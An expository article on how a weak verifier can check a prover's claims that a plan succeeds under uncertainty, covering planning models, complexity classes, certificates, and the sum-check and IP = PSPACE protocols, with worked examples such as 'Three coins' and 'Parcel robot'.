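# Interactive proofs and certificates for checking plans under uncertainty

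## Plans under uncertainty and what it means to check one

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. When actions can have more than one outcome, a plan of a few lines can have an astronomical number of possible runs, so someone can understand every line without knowing whether the plan works. Interactive proofs come from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. In an interactive proof, a powerful party that need not be trusted convinces a much weaker party of a fact that the weaker party could not have established alone. The two subjects meet in the problem of how someone with modest computing power can check another party's claim that a plan will succeed.

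### The planning model

A planning model describes the world with n true/false variables, such as "the door is open". A state gives every variable a value, so there are 2ⁿ states. In the form that *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) uses for its planning software, the model also has a starting state, a goal (some variables that must be true at the end) and a set of actions. Each action has a precondition, which lists the variables that must be true before the agent can use it, and a list of possible effects. An effect makes some variables true and others false. Each time the agent uses an action, exactly one of its effects occurs. The agent can't choose which one, but it sees the resulting state.

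A probabilistic model also gives the probability of each outcome of an action. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk represent these probabilities with a small decision tree for each action and variable, whose leaves give the probability that the variable will be true after the action. Anyone with these trees can quickly draw a random next state with the right probabilities. They can also calculate the exact probability of moving from one state to another by multiplying one number per variable. A verifier that can only query a simulator is much worse off, because it gets random draws but not the exact probabilities.

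A flat model instead lists every state in a table. With 300 variables, that table would have 2³⁰⁰ rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, while the variable-based description might fit on a few pages. Most of the difficulty in checking plans comes from this difference in size.

### Step-by-step plans, policies and loops

A step-by-step plan, the simplest kind, is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent carries out whatever happens. An acyclic plan can branch on what the agent observes but never returns to an earlier step, so it ends after a known number of actions. A looping plan can return to earlier steps. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and it loops whenever a state can recur.

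Littman and colleagues illustrate the differences with the example of building a sand castle. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building then succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Digging twice and then building succeeds with probability 0.4375. An acyclic plan that digs up to three times, but stops as soon as there is a moat, raises this to 0.46875 and needs 1.75 digs on average. A looping plan that keeps trying until the castle stands succeeds with probability 1, but how long it will take can't be known in advance.

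Two smaller examples will serve for the methods in later sections.

**Three coins.** A plan uses three fair random bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃. It succeeds if x₁ = 1 or if x₂ = x₃ = 1. Of the eight equally likely outcomes, four have x₁ = 1, and one more, (0, 1, 1), has x₂ = x₃ = 1. The plan therefore succeeds with probability 5/8.

**Parcel robot.** A robot starts at the door of a room and has to deliver a parcel that lies inside. Its policy is to push when it is at the door and to lift the parcel when it is in the room. Pushing gets it into the room with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it at the door. Lifting leads to delivery with probability 3/4 and otherwise puts the robot back at the door. The chance of delivery is 3/8 within two steps, 9/16 within three and 45/64 within four. From either place, the robot delivers the parcel within the next two steps with probability at least 3/8, so the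 chance that it still hasn't done so after 2k steps is at most (5/8)ᵏ. This bound tends to zero as k grows, so the robot eventually delivers the parcel with probability 1.

### Four claims about a plan

"This plan works" can mean several things, and the right method of checking depends on which one the prover has in mind.

The strictest claim is universal success within a fixed number of steps, which means that the plan reaches the goal in at most h actions whatever outcomes occur. One bad run makes the claim false. Three coins fails this test, since (0, 0, 0) is a possible outcome. Parcel robot fails it for every h, because the door can resist h pushes in a row.

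It would be odd to call the robot's policy bad on those grounds, and planners have a weaker standard for policies that retry. A policy is strong cyclic if the goal can still be reached from every state the policy can reach. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (Pereira, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) defines this in terms of runs, requiring that every run from the start that has not yet reached the goal have some continuation that reaches it. The parcel robot's policy meets this condition because the robot is never more than two lucky outcomes from delivery.

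An assumption called fairness is needed to get from "can still reach the goal" to "will reach it". *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) defines fairness to mean that if the agent takes an action infinitely often in some state, each possible outcome must occur infinitely often. Fairness holds when the outcomes have fixed positive probabilities, and a strong cyclic policy then succeeds with probability 1, whatever the exact probabilities are. Fairness fails if an opponent always holds the door shut. Being strong cyclic also sets no limit on how long a policy takes, so the robot's policy would still be strong cyclic if pushing worked one time in a billion.

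In the remaining claims, a prover asserts that the success probability is at least some threshold θ, either within h steps or with no limit on steps. Three coins meets a threshold of 0.6 but not 0.65. Parcel robot meets a threshold of 0.7 within four steps, and every threshold up to 1 with no limit on steps.

### How hard the check is for a verifier alone

Consider first what a verifier could do without help. For a policy and a step limit, there is a textbook calculation that works backwards from the goal. Let pₖ(s) be the probability of reaching the goal from state s within k steps. It is 1 for every goal state, and p₀(s) is 0 for every other state. For a non-goal state s where the policy takes action a,

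pₖ₊₁(s) = Σ t(s, a, s′) · pₖ(s′),

where t(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all states s′. On Parcel robot this takes a minute with a pencil. On a model with 300 variables each round fills in a table of 2³⁰⁰ numbers.

Inspecting only the states that a policy visits does not avoid this problem. Schmalz and Jain point out that confirming that a policy avoids all failure states requires at least looking at each state in its policy graph, which contains every state the policy can reach. This graph can be very large even when the policy is small. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) gives an example in which a strong cyclic policy with 2m internal states passes through a number of world states exponential in m.

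Complexity theory sorts such problems into classes. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it, so a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for all the others.

Checking universal success within h steps is in coNP, the class of yes/no questions for which every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a single failing run. Throughout, h is at most polynomial in the length of the model's description, so a run is short enough to write down. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* shows that checking a given action sequence against every possible outcome is coNP-complete, provided that one can quickly tell whether an action is possible in a given state. A variant of Three coins shows why the problem is hard. Given any logical formula over n variables, the plan flips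 a coin for each variable and succeeds if the formula comes out true. The plan succeeds on every outcome exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding whether a formula has this property is a standard coNP-complete problem.

Finding the probability that a plan succeeds within h steps is a counting problem. The class #P consists of functions that count how many of the possible coin sequences make a fast coin-flipping program accept. The class PP consists of the yes/no questions that ask whether more than half of those sequences do. Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating a step-by-step or acyclic plan is PP-complete. To prove hardness, they turn a formula into a model with one action, which draws a random assignment and evaluates the formula. The one-step plan succeeds with probability above 1/2 exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula.

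The other half of their proof reduces evaluating any plan to counting. If the model writes each probability with b bits, a transition of probability ν can be split into ν·2ᵇ equally likely branches, which gives 2ᵇʰ branches after h steps. The success probability is the number of branches that end at the goal, divided by 2ᵇʰ. In Three coins it is 5/8. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (1997), in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, obtain the same class for "at least θ" as the longer paper does for "more than θ". Every possible value is a multiple of a known unit, so a tiny shift in θ turns one question into the other. Random simulation does not remove the difficulty, since the threshold may fall between two neighbouring counts out of 2³⁰⁰.

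There is good reason to think that counting is harder than finding one bad run. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog about a recent result in algebraic computation, cites Toda's theorem that the entire polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes with NP and coNP near its base, reduces to #P.

Plans that loop without a step limit are even harder to evaluate. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating looping plans is PSPACE-complete, even when no action has a random outcome. Their construction takes any computation that fits in polynomial memory and records the contents of that memory in the model's variables. The model's only action carries out one step of the computation, and the plan repeats that action. The plan reaches its goal if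 and only if the computation accepts. Such a run can last for exponentially many steps, as when a counter with n binary digits runs from all zeros to all ones.

The same construction makes checking strong cyclic success PSPACE-hard, because a model without uncertainty has only one run, and the policy is strong cyclic exactly when that run reaches the goal. For the upper bound, *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* (2016) shows that polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a policy always reaches its main goal. The check can follow a run while storing only the current state. A similar search also decides whether a policy can reach a state from which the goal is unreachable.

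| Claim about a given plan | Difficulty for a verifier alone |
|---|---|
| Succeeds on every outcome within h steps | coNP-complete |
| Success probability at least θ within h steps | PP-complete |
| Strong cyclic success | PSPACE-complete |
| Success probability at least θ, no step limit | PSPACE-complete |

All of the table's entries are for models written with variables. For flat models, Littman and colleagues place the evaluation of acyclic and looping plans in a class inside P, the set of problems solvable in polynomial time. The table also assumes that coNP, PP and PSPACE differ from P, which nobody has proved. If all three equalled P, a verifier would need no prover. Few researchers expect this, but even P versus NP, the best-known question of this kind, remained open in December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers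 not to expect AI to settle it soon.

### Checking a plan and finding one

Deciding whether any successful plan exists is usually harder than checking a given plan, since it adds a search to the check. For acyclic plans no larger than the model's description, Littman and colleagues found that this problem is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that one can solve by guessing a short answer and then settling PP questions about it. Similarly, *Answer Set Planning* (2022) reports that deciding whether a polynomial-length plan can work from every possible starting state is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, which combines a guess with a coNP check. For small looping plans, the search does not raise the complexity class, and deciding existence and evaluating a given plan are both PSPACE-complete.

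Without a limit on the plan's size, deciding whether one exists becomes complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Aminof and colleagues cite the same bound for policies that must succeed against every outcome. EXP is larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve these problems, even if P equals NP. This is partly because, for some models, every solution is too long to write down.

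A verifier who receives a finished plan can leave all of that to whoever found it. The methods in the following sections are for this case, where the verifier has the plan and the claim and needs to check whether the claim is true.

### Provers, verifiers and certificates

The prover makes the claim. It may have unlimited computing power and may be dishonest. The verifier decides whether to accept the claim. It is trusted but weak, which formally means it must finish in time polynomial in the size of the planning model and the plan.

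A useful proof system is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. The soundness error is the largest probability with which any prover, even one with unlimited computing power, can get a false claim accepted. A system that is sound only against provers with limited computing power is called an argument. The verifier can reduce a soundness error of s to sᵏ by running the protocol k times with fresh random choices and accepting only if every run passes.

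The simplest way to prove something is to send a certificate, a single message that the verifier checks without further questions. A failing run certifies that a plan does not always succeed, because the verifier can replay it, confirm that the model allows each outcome, and see that the run never reaches the goal. Certifying that a plan always succeeds is harder, because one short message must cover exponentially many runs. Some plans have enough structure to make this possible, using invariants and ranking functions. But if every true claim of universal success had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

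All of this concerns the model, and no proof system can correct a model that is wrong. If the model gives the push a probability of 1/2 of opening the door, but the real door is locked, even a flawless proof that the robot will deliver its parcel is useless.

### What random questions add

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover randomly chosen questions and then accepts or rejects. Babai, and independently Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, introduced the idea in 1985. Interactive proofs add conversation and coin flips to certificates, and both additions matter. If the verifier never flipped a coin, the prover could predict every question and send all its answers at once as a certificate.

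The standard illustration uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A prover can certify that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling. To certify that two graphs are not isomorphic, the prover would have to rule out all n! relabellings of n points, and nobody knows a short certificate that does so for every pair. A claim of universal success is similar, because the prover must also rule out a huge number of possibilities.

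Suppose the prover claims that G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic. The protocol goes as follows.

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose G₀ or G₁, shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random, and sends the result, H, to the prover.
2. The prover replies with the graph it believes H came from.
3. The verifier accepts if the reply matches the secret coin, and rejects otherwise.

Suppose G₀ is a hexagon and G₁ is two separate triangles. Each has six points, and every point has two neighbours, so counting neighbours does not tell them apart. But no relabelling turns one into the other. H is in one piece if it came from G₀ and in two if it came from G₁, so an honest prover can always name its origin correctly. For larger pairs this may take a great deal of computation, but the protocol doesn't limit the prover's computation, so completeness is still perfect.

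If the claim is false, the graphs are isomorphic, and a random shuffle of G₀ produces exactly the same distribution of graphs as a random shuffle of G₁. H then carries no information about the coin, so the prover answers correctly with probability 1/2, however powerful it is. After 20 independent rounds, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million.

The verifier does nothing harder than shuffle labels and compare bits, and it never learns why the graphs differ. It can't be certain that they do, but it can make its probability of error as small as it likes, and that probability depends only on its own coin flips.

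The coin must stay secret in this protocol, since a prover who saw it could always reply correctly. However, Goldwasser and Sipser showed in 1986 that any interactive proof with secret coins can be converted into one with public coins by adding two rounds. The sum-check protocol, which handles success probabilities, already uses public coins. Its verifier announces each random number only after the prover has committed to an answer.

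## Checking a success probability with the sum-check protocol

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) showed that coNP-complete problems have interactive proofs. Complexity theorists had believed that none did, and that interactive proofs could do little more than certificates. The paper's protocol lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a permanent. For a square table with a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 wherever the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Every counting problem in #P reduces to computing permanents, so the protocol covers all of them, including the success probability of a plan with a step limit.

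Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, then found a more direct version based on counting the assignments that make a logical formula true. This version suits plans better. The prover and verifier turn the claim about the plan into a count, then turn the count into a sum of values of a polynomial, which the sum-check protocol checks.

### From a plan to a count

As in the earlier reduction to counting, suppose all the plan's randomness within h steps comes from a string of m fair coin flips. The claim that the plan succeeds with probability p within h steps then means that exactly p·2ᵐ of the 2ᵐ strings lead the plan to succeed.

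To express success as a formula, the two parties "unroll" the plan by giving each step its own copy of the state variables. For Parcel robot, let roomₜ be true if, after t steps, the robot is in the room and has not yet delivered the parcel. Let doneₜ be true if it has delivered the parcel. If both are false, the robot is at the door. Each step uses two random bits, uₜ and vₜ. A push works if uₜ = 1, which happens half the time. A lift works unless both bits are 0, so it works three-quarters of the time. Two rules describe a step:

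- roomₜ₊₁ is true exactly when roomₜ and doneₜ are both false and uₜ is true.
- doneₜ₊₁ is true exactly when doneₜ is true, or when roomₜ is true and at least one of uₜ and vₜ is true.

The complete formula consists of these rules for every step, the starting state, and the requirement that the parcel has arrived by the end. With four steps there are eight random bits and 256 possible strings, of which 180 succeed. The success probability is therefore 180/256 = 45/64, which matches the earlier backwards calculation.

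Once `done` becomes true it stays true, even if the run has random bits left over. Every setting of the leftover bits counts as a success, so a run that finishes early gets its proper weight. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges and colleagues, 2021) handles early finishes the same way, by making the target states "absorbing", so that a run that enters one never leaves.

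The variables roomₜ and doneₜ are auxiliary, meaning that the random bits determine their values. Writing the final state directly in terms of the random bits would eliminate them, but the expression can then grow exponentially with h, because each step may refer several times to the previous state. With auxiliary variables, the formula grows only in proportion to h. A complicated policy needs more auxiliary variables to hold the intermediate results of choosing an action.

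Auxiliary variables must not change the count. Each random string must extend to exactly one valid setting of them, which is why the rules use "exactly when". In Three coins, suppose a stands for "x₂ and x₃ are both 1". The formula "a is true exactly when x₂ = x₃ = 1, and x₁ or a is true" has the correct five satisfying assignments. If the rule were instead "a is true *only if* x₂ = x₃ = 1", the string (1, 1, 1) would satisfy the formula both with a = 0 and with a = 1. The count would be six, and the plan would appear to succeed with probability 3/4.

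The number of variables grows with h, so this method doesn't directly handle plans that run for exponentially many steps. The next section covers those.

### Biased coins, thresholds and universal success

The two parties can give each outcome a weight instead of building a biased coin from several fair ones. In *Reasoning with Probabilities*, Salmani and Derkinderen (2026) define the weighted model count of a formula as the total weight of the assignments that satisfy it. Each variable has one weight for true and another for false, and the weight of an assignment is the product of the weights of its values. In one of their examples, the formula is "c or not s", where c is true with probability 0.5 and s with probability 0.3. The three satisfying assignments weigh 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35, so the formula is true with probability 0.85.

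The sum-check protocol works best with whole-number weights. In Parcel robot, a push can have weight 1 for success and 1 for failure, and a lift can have weight 3 for success and 1 for failure. The only way to deliver the parcel within two steps is a successful push followed by a successful lift. That run has weight 1 × 3 = 3 out of a total of 2 × 4 = 8, so the success probability is 3/8. Auxiliary variables have weight 1 whether true or false.

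To prove that the success probability is at least θ, the prover states the exact count of successes. The verifier divides it by 2ᵐ, compares the result with θ, and then uses the protocol to check the count. In the Three coins example with a threshold of 0.6, the prover claims five successes, since 5/8 = 0.625. For a threshold of 0.65, it would have to claim at least six, which is false. The protocol checks for equality, so the prover can't safely claim too few successes either.

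Universal success is the claim that the number of failing strings is zero. To count failures, the two parties keep all the rules for the steps but require done to be false at the end. Three coins has three failing strings: (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The claim doesn't depend on the probabilities, so the encoding only has to give each possible outcome at least one string. If an action has three outcomes and the encoding uses two bits to choose between them, the fourth setting of the bits can repeat one of the outcomes, which changes how many strings fail but not whether any do.

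### From a formula to a polynomial

Arithmetization rewrites a formula as a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Logic | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a |
| a and b | ab |
| a or b | a + b − ab |
| a and b have the same value | 1 − a − b + 2ab |

The success condition of Three coins is "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃", so its polynomial is

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃.

P equals 1 on the five successful strings and 0 on the other three, so its values over all eight strings sum to 5. For an unrolled plan, the polynomial is a product with one factor for each rule, and it equals 1 only when the assignment obeys every rule and ends at the goal. Weights add more factors. For a lift that succeeds when the variable y is 1, the factor is 1 + 2y, which equals 3 for success and 1 for failure.

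Writing the formula as a polynomial is useful because a polynomial, unlike a formula, also has values at inputs such as x₁ = 10. These values don't describe the plan, but the verifier can use them to catch errors.

The two parties do all arithmetic modulo a prime q, keeping only the remainder after division by q. The numbers from 0 to q − 1 form a finite field, which allows addition, subtraction, multiplication, and division by anything except zero. The prime must be larger than any possible count. Modulo 3, for example, the three failures in Three coins would equal zero, and a prover could "prove" that the plan never fails. For the permanent of an N × N table of zeros and ones, which is at most N!, Lund and colleagues use a prime between N! and 2N!. The prover chooses it and supplies a short proof that it is prime.

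### Why a random point exposes a false polynomial

The degree of a one-variable polynomial is the highest power of the variable in it. In a field, a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, because each root r contributes a factor X − r, and more than d such factors would make the degree too high. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d. These bounds fail if the modulus isn't prime. Modulo 8, for instance, X² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots: 1, 3, 5 and 7.

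If a prover sends a false polynomial of degree at most d in place of the true one, the two differ at a randomly chosen point with probability at least 1 − d/q. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. A nonzero polynomial of total degree d is zero at a random point with probability at most d/q.

The verifier can't check that a plan is safe just by applying the lemma without a prover. It could write a polynomial that equals 1 on every failing string and evaluate it at a random point, but this would test whether the polynomial is zero everywhere, while the claim is only about 0/1 inputs. For example, the polynomial x − x² is zero at 0 and 1 but nonzero everywhere else. Computational Complexity points out that a randomized algorithm can quickly tell whether a small circuit of additions and multiplications computes the zero polynomial, while deciding whether a simple circuit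 of ANDs and ORs is ever true is NP-complete.

### The protocol, round by round

Let F be a polynomial in N variables whose degree in each variable is at most d. The prover claims that the values of F over all 2ᴺ settings of the variables to 0 or 1 add up to C.

1. The prover sends a one-variable polynomial g₁(X). It should equal the sum of F(X, x₂, …, x_N) over all 0/1 values of x₂, …, x_N. The verifier rejects if g₁ has degree above d or if g₁(0) + g₁(1) ≠ C. Otherwise it picks a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover.
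2. In each later round i, the prover sends gᵢ(X). It should equal the sum of F(r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, X, xᵢ₊₁, …, x_N) over all 0/1 values of the remaining variables. The verifier checks the degree, checks that gᵢ(0) + gᵢ(1) = gᵢ₋₁(rᵢ₋₁), and sends a new random element rᵢ.
3. After round N, the verifier calculates F(r₁, …, r_N) for itself and accepts if the result equals g_N(r_N).

The total C is the sum of the terms with x₁ = 0 and the terms with x₁ = 1. If the verifier checked these two halves separately and kept splitting them, it would end up with 2ᴺ claims to check. Instead, it uses the polynomial g₁, whose values at 0 and 1 are the two halves, and replaces both with a single claim about g₁(r₁), so it has only one claim to check at any time.

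The original protocol for the permanent uses the same step. To merge claims about the permanents of two tables A and B, Lund and colleagues treat the permanent of A + x(B − A) as a polynomial in x. The polynomial equals the permanent of A at x = 0 and that of B at x = 1, and the verifier then checks it at one random x.

In *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications*, Chiesa, Forbes and Spooner (2017) describe sum-check as a reduction from a claim about a sum to a claim about one value of the polynomial F. Until the last step, the verifier needs only the fact that F has low degree. In the last step it must evaluate F at one point, which it can do because it has the model's written rules. A simulator that only produces sample runs would not be enough, because it can't supply the value of F at a point like (10, 7, 4).

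### Three coins: an honest prover

In Three coins, the prover claims that the sum is 5, and both parties work modulo 101. P has degree 1 in each variable, so each polynomial the prover sends is linear.

For the first message, the prover leaves x₁ as X and adds up the values at the four settings of x₂ and x₃. Three settings contribute X each, and the fourth, x₂ = x₃ = 1, contributes X + 1 − X = 1, so the message is 3X + 1. If the verifier's random numbers are 10, 7 and 4, the rest of the run goes as follows.

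| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Random number | Claimed value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3X + 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 10 | 31 |
| 2 | 20 − 9X | 20 + 11 = 31 | 7 | 58 |
| 3 | 10 − 63X | 10 + 48 = 58 | 4 | 61 |

In the second round x₁ is 10. Setting x₃ = 0 gives 10, and setting x₃ = 1 gives 10 − 9X, so the message is their sum, 20 − 9X. At X = 7 this equals −43, which is 58 modulo 101. In the third round no variables are left to sum over, so the message is P(10, 7, X).

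The verifier finishes by putting the three random numbers into P:

P(10, 7, 4) = 10 + 28 − 280 = −242,

which is 61 modulo 101. This matches the last claimed value, so the verifier accepts the claim of 5/8. An honest prover always passes, whatever numbers the verifier draws.

### Three coins: a false claim of 7/8

Now suppose that the prover claims seven successes. If it sends the true polynomial 3X + 1, the verifier finds that 1 + 4 isn't 7 and rejects at once. To survive the first check, the prover has to send a false polynomial. One possibility is 5X + 1, since 1 + 6 = 7. With the same random numbers as before, a determined cheat might continue like this:

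| Round | True polynomial | Prover sends | Random number | True value there | Claimed value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3X + 1 | 5X + 1 | 10 | 31 | 51 |
| 2 | 20 − 9X | 20 + 11X | 7 | 58 | 97 |
| 3 | 10 − 63X | 10 − 24X | 4 | 61 | 15 |

Every message passes its check (20 + 31 = 51 in the second round, and 10 + 87 = 97 in the third). But each false claim forces the prover to make another in the next round, until it has to claim that P(10, 7, 4) is 15. The verifier calculates that it is 61 and rejects.

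A cheating prover escapes detection only if the verifier picks a point where the false line crosses the true one. In this run, all three crossings are at X = 0. If the verifier drew 0 in the first round, the claimed and true values would both be 1, so the remaining claim would be true and the prover could answer honestly from then on. Two different lines cross at most once, so the chance of escaping detection in each round is at most 1/101. Over three rounds, the best possible cheat succeeds with probability 1 − (100/101)³, or about 2.94%. The standard bound adds the three per-round risks, giving 3/101, or about 2.97%.

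The prover must send its polynomial before it sees the random number. If it knew in advance that r₁ would be 10, it could send 72X + 18. Modulo 101, this polynomial equals 18 and 90 at the two endpoints, which add up to 7, and 31 at X = 10, which is the true value. The prover could then answer every later question honestly, and the verifier would accept a success probability of 7/8.

### The general error bound

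The same argument works for any polynomial. If the claim at the start of a round is false, the prover's polynomial can't be the true one, because the true one would fail the check on its values at 0 and 1. The two polynomials agree at no more than d points, so the claim passed to the next round is also false, except with probability at most d/q. If every claim stays false to the end, the verifier's own calculation exposes the last one. Adding up the risk over N rounds gives

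soundness error ≤ N·d/q,

or the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the field. The bound holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, because it depends only on the number of points where two polynomials can agree.

A larger prime reduces the error without adding rounds. With the prime q = 2⁶¹ − 1, the three-round protocol for Three coins has an error bound of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, down from 3/101.

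### What it costs each side

Each of the prover's messages is a polynomial of degree at most d, so d + 1 field elements are enough to describe it. In total, the prover sends N(d + 1) field elements and the verifier sends N. The verifier does a few additions and multiplications for each element it receives, then evaluates F once, which takes time roughly proportional to the length of the formula.

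Suppose an unrolled plan has 100 random bits and 900 auxiliary variables, and each variable appears in at most six factors, each of degree 1 in that variable. Then N = 1,000 and d = 6, and the sum has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms. With the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, the prover sends 7,000 numbers, or about 110 kilobytes, and the soundness error is below 10⁻³⁴.

The verifier saves work by leaving most of the computation to the prover. If the prover adds up the terms one by one, it must evaluate F at up to (d + 1)·2ᴺ points over the whole protocol. Chiesa and colleagues note that the partial sums in its messages are in general #P-hard to compute. Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing*, identifies the honest prover's superpolynomial running time as the protocol's main limitation for general-purpose use. Later sections describe faster provers for computations with more structure.

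The protocol also needs one round of interaction for each variable. Lund and colleagues explain that the number of rounds can be cut by any constant factor. But if a fixed number of rounds were enough for permanents of every size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to one of its lower levels, which few complexity theorists expect.

### Why the verifier can't be expected to count alone

Toda's theorem implies that exact counting is at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. But no one has proved that fast counting is impossible, and some of the evidence for its hardness has changed recently. Simulated runs, covered in a later section, give only estimates.

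3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-variable clauses can be true. Until October 2026, many researchers assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that also counts solutions. For clauses of any fixed size, the exponent of the algorithm's running time is proportional to n·log log n/√(log n) instead of n.

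This is of little use to a verifier. As a fraction of n, the exponent falls by only about a quarter when the number of variables grows from 65,536 to 2⁶⁴. Since n includes the auxiliary variables, trying all 2¹⁰⁰ random strings may well be faster in the example with 1,000 variables, and even that is far from feasible.

There is now also a proof that counting is hard for one restricted kind of computation. An algebraic circuit computes a polynomial using only additions and multiplications. VP is the class of polynomial families, with one polynomial for each input size, that small algebraic circuits can compute. VNP is the class of families obtained by taking a family in VP and summing each polynomial over all 0/1 settings of some of its variables. The sum-check protocol checks sums of this kind. The permanent is one of the hardest members of VNP.

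On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the results. Anthropic proved that circuits for the permanent of an n × n table need size at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The best known circuits have size about 2ⁿ, which leaves a very wide gap between the two bounds.

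These proofs settle the algebraic version of the question but not the ordinary one. A computer can do more than add and multiply; for example, it can inspect the individual bits of a number and choose its next step accordingly. Computational Complexity notes that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply the corresponding statement about ordinary circuits. A fast counting program for the verifier is therefore still logically possible, though unlikely.

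This all concerns the hardest cases, and some plans are much easier. Holtzen and colleagues consider a group of factories whose workers decide each day whether to strike, with different probabilities at each factory. They ask how likely it is that all the factories will be on strike at once within h days. With three factories, there are 8 paths over one day and 64 over two. Storm and Prism, two leading programs for analysing probabilistic models, couldn't handle more than 15 factories. But because the factories act independently, the chance that all of them strike on the first day is the product of their individual probabilities.

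Holtzen and colleagues built a tool, Rubicon, that uses this kind of structure. It stores all the successful paths in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a true/false function, and calculates the probability in time proportional to the size of the diagram. It handled models with about ten times as many states as the other programs could, but it also ran out of time as the models grew. When a plan's diagram is small enough, the verifier can count the successes itself and doesn't need a prover.

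## Long-running plans and the IP = PSPACE protocol

The sum-check protocol relies on unrolling the plan, and some policies run too long for that. A policy that works through every setting of 300 switches may take 2³⁰⁰ steps, so the unrolled formula would need 2³⁰⁰ copies of the model's rules. A lower step limit would change the claim being checked, since the policy may reach its goal only at the end.

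Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that IP, the class of problems that have interactive proofs, is exactly PSPACE. Strong cyclic success and success probability with no step limit are both in PSPACE, so a prover can still convince a polynomial-time verifier of either for such plans. A timeline in *Lecture Notes 22* dates the result to 26 December 1989, thirteen days after the counting protocol of Lund and colleagues.

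### Halving a path

A policy defines a graph whose points are states, with an arrow from one state to another if the policy's action in the first can lead to the second. If the policy has memory, its contents are part of the state. Runs stop at the goal. To write strong cyclic success as a short formula, the parties need a short way to express "there is a path from X to Y".

In a model with n variables, a shortest path never visits any of the 2ⁿ states twice, so paths of up to 2ⁿ steps are long enough. Let Rₖ(X, Y) mean that Y can be reached from X in at most k steps. R₁(X, Y) is true if X and Y are the same state or if there is an arrow from X to Y. A path of up to 2k steps exists when some midpoint Z splits it into two paths of up to k steps. With ∃ for "there exists" and ∀ for "for all",

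R₂ₖ(X, Y) = ∃Z [Rₖ(X, Z) and Rₖ(Z, Y)].

This formula contains Rₖ twice, so after n doublings it has 2ⁿ copies of R₁, which is no better than unrolling. One universal quantifier lets both halves share a single copy:

R₂ₖ(X, Y) = ∃Z ∀U,V [if (U, V) is (X, Z) or (Z, Y), then Rₖ(U, V)].

U and V range over all pairs of states, but the condition matters for only two pairs. In Parcel robot, a two-step path leads from the door to delivery with the room as its midpoint, so these pairs are (door, room) and (room, delivered). A single arrow connects the states in each pair.

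Each doubling adds three states' worth of variables and a few comparisons. For a model with 300 variables, 300 doublings cover paths of 2³⁰⁰ steps. They add 270,000 variables, but the formula still has only one copy of the model's rules. If R stands for the final formula, the policy is strong cyclic when

∀S [if R(start, S), then ∃G (G is a goal state and R(S, G))].

Standard rules of logic move all the quantifiers to the front. The result is a quantified Boolean formula, a string of ∀s and ∃s followed by an ordinary logical formula. Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

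A shorter formula isn't necessarily easier to solve. In *Space-Efficient Bounded Model Checking*, Katz, Hanna and Dershowitz (2007) tried the unrolled and compact encodings on hardware-checking problems from Intel. General-purpose solvers for quantified formulas could solve almost none of the compact versions, while ordinary solvers solved many of the unrolled ones, mostly within seconds. The compact formula is useful here because the prover does the solving and the verifier only has to read the formula.

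### Why random spot checks fail

A quantified formula can be read as a game. One player chooses values for the ∃ variables and tries to make the formula true, and an opponent chooses values for the ∀ variables and tries to make it false. The formula is true exactly when the first player can always win.

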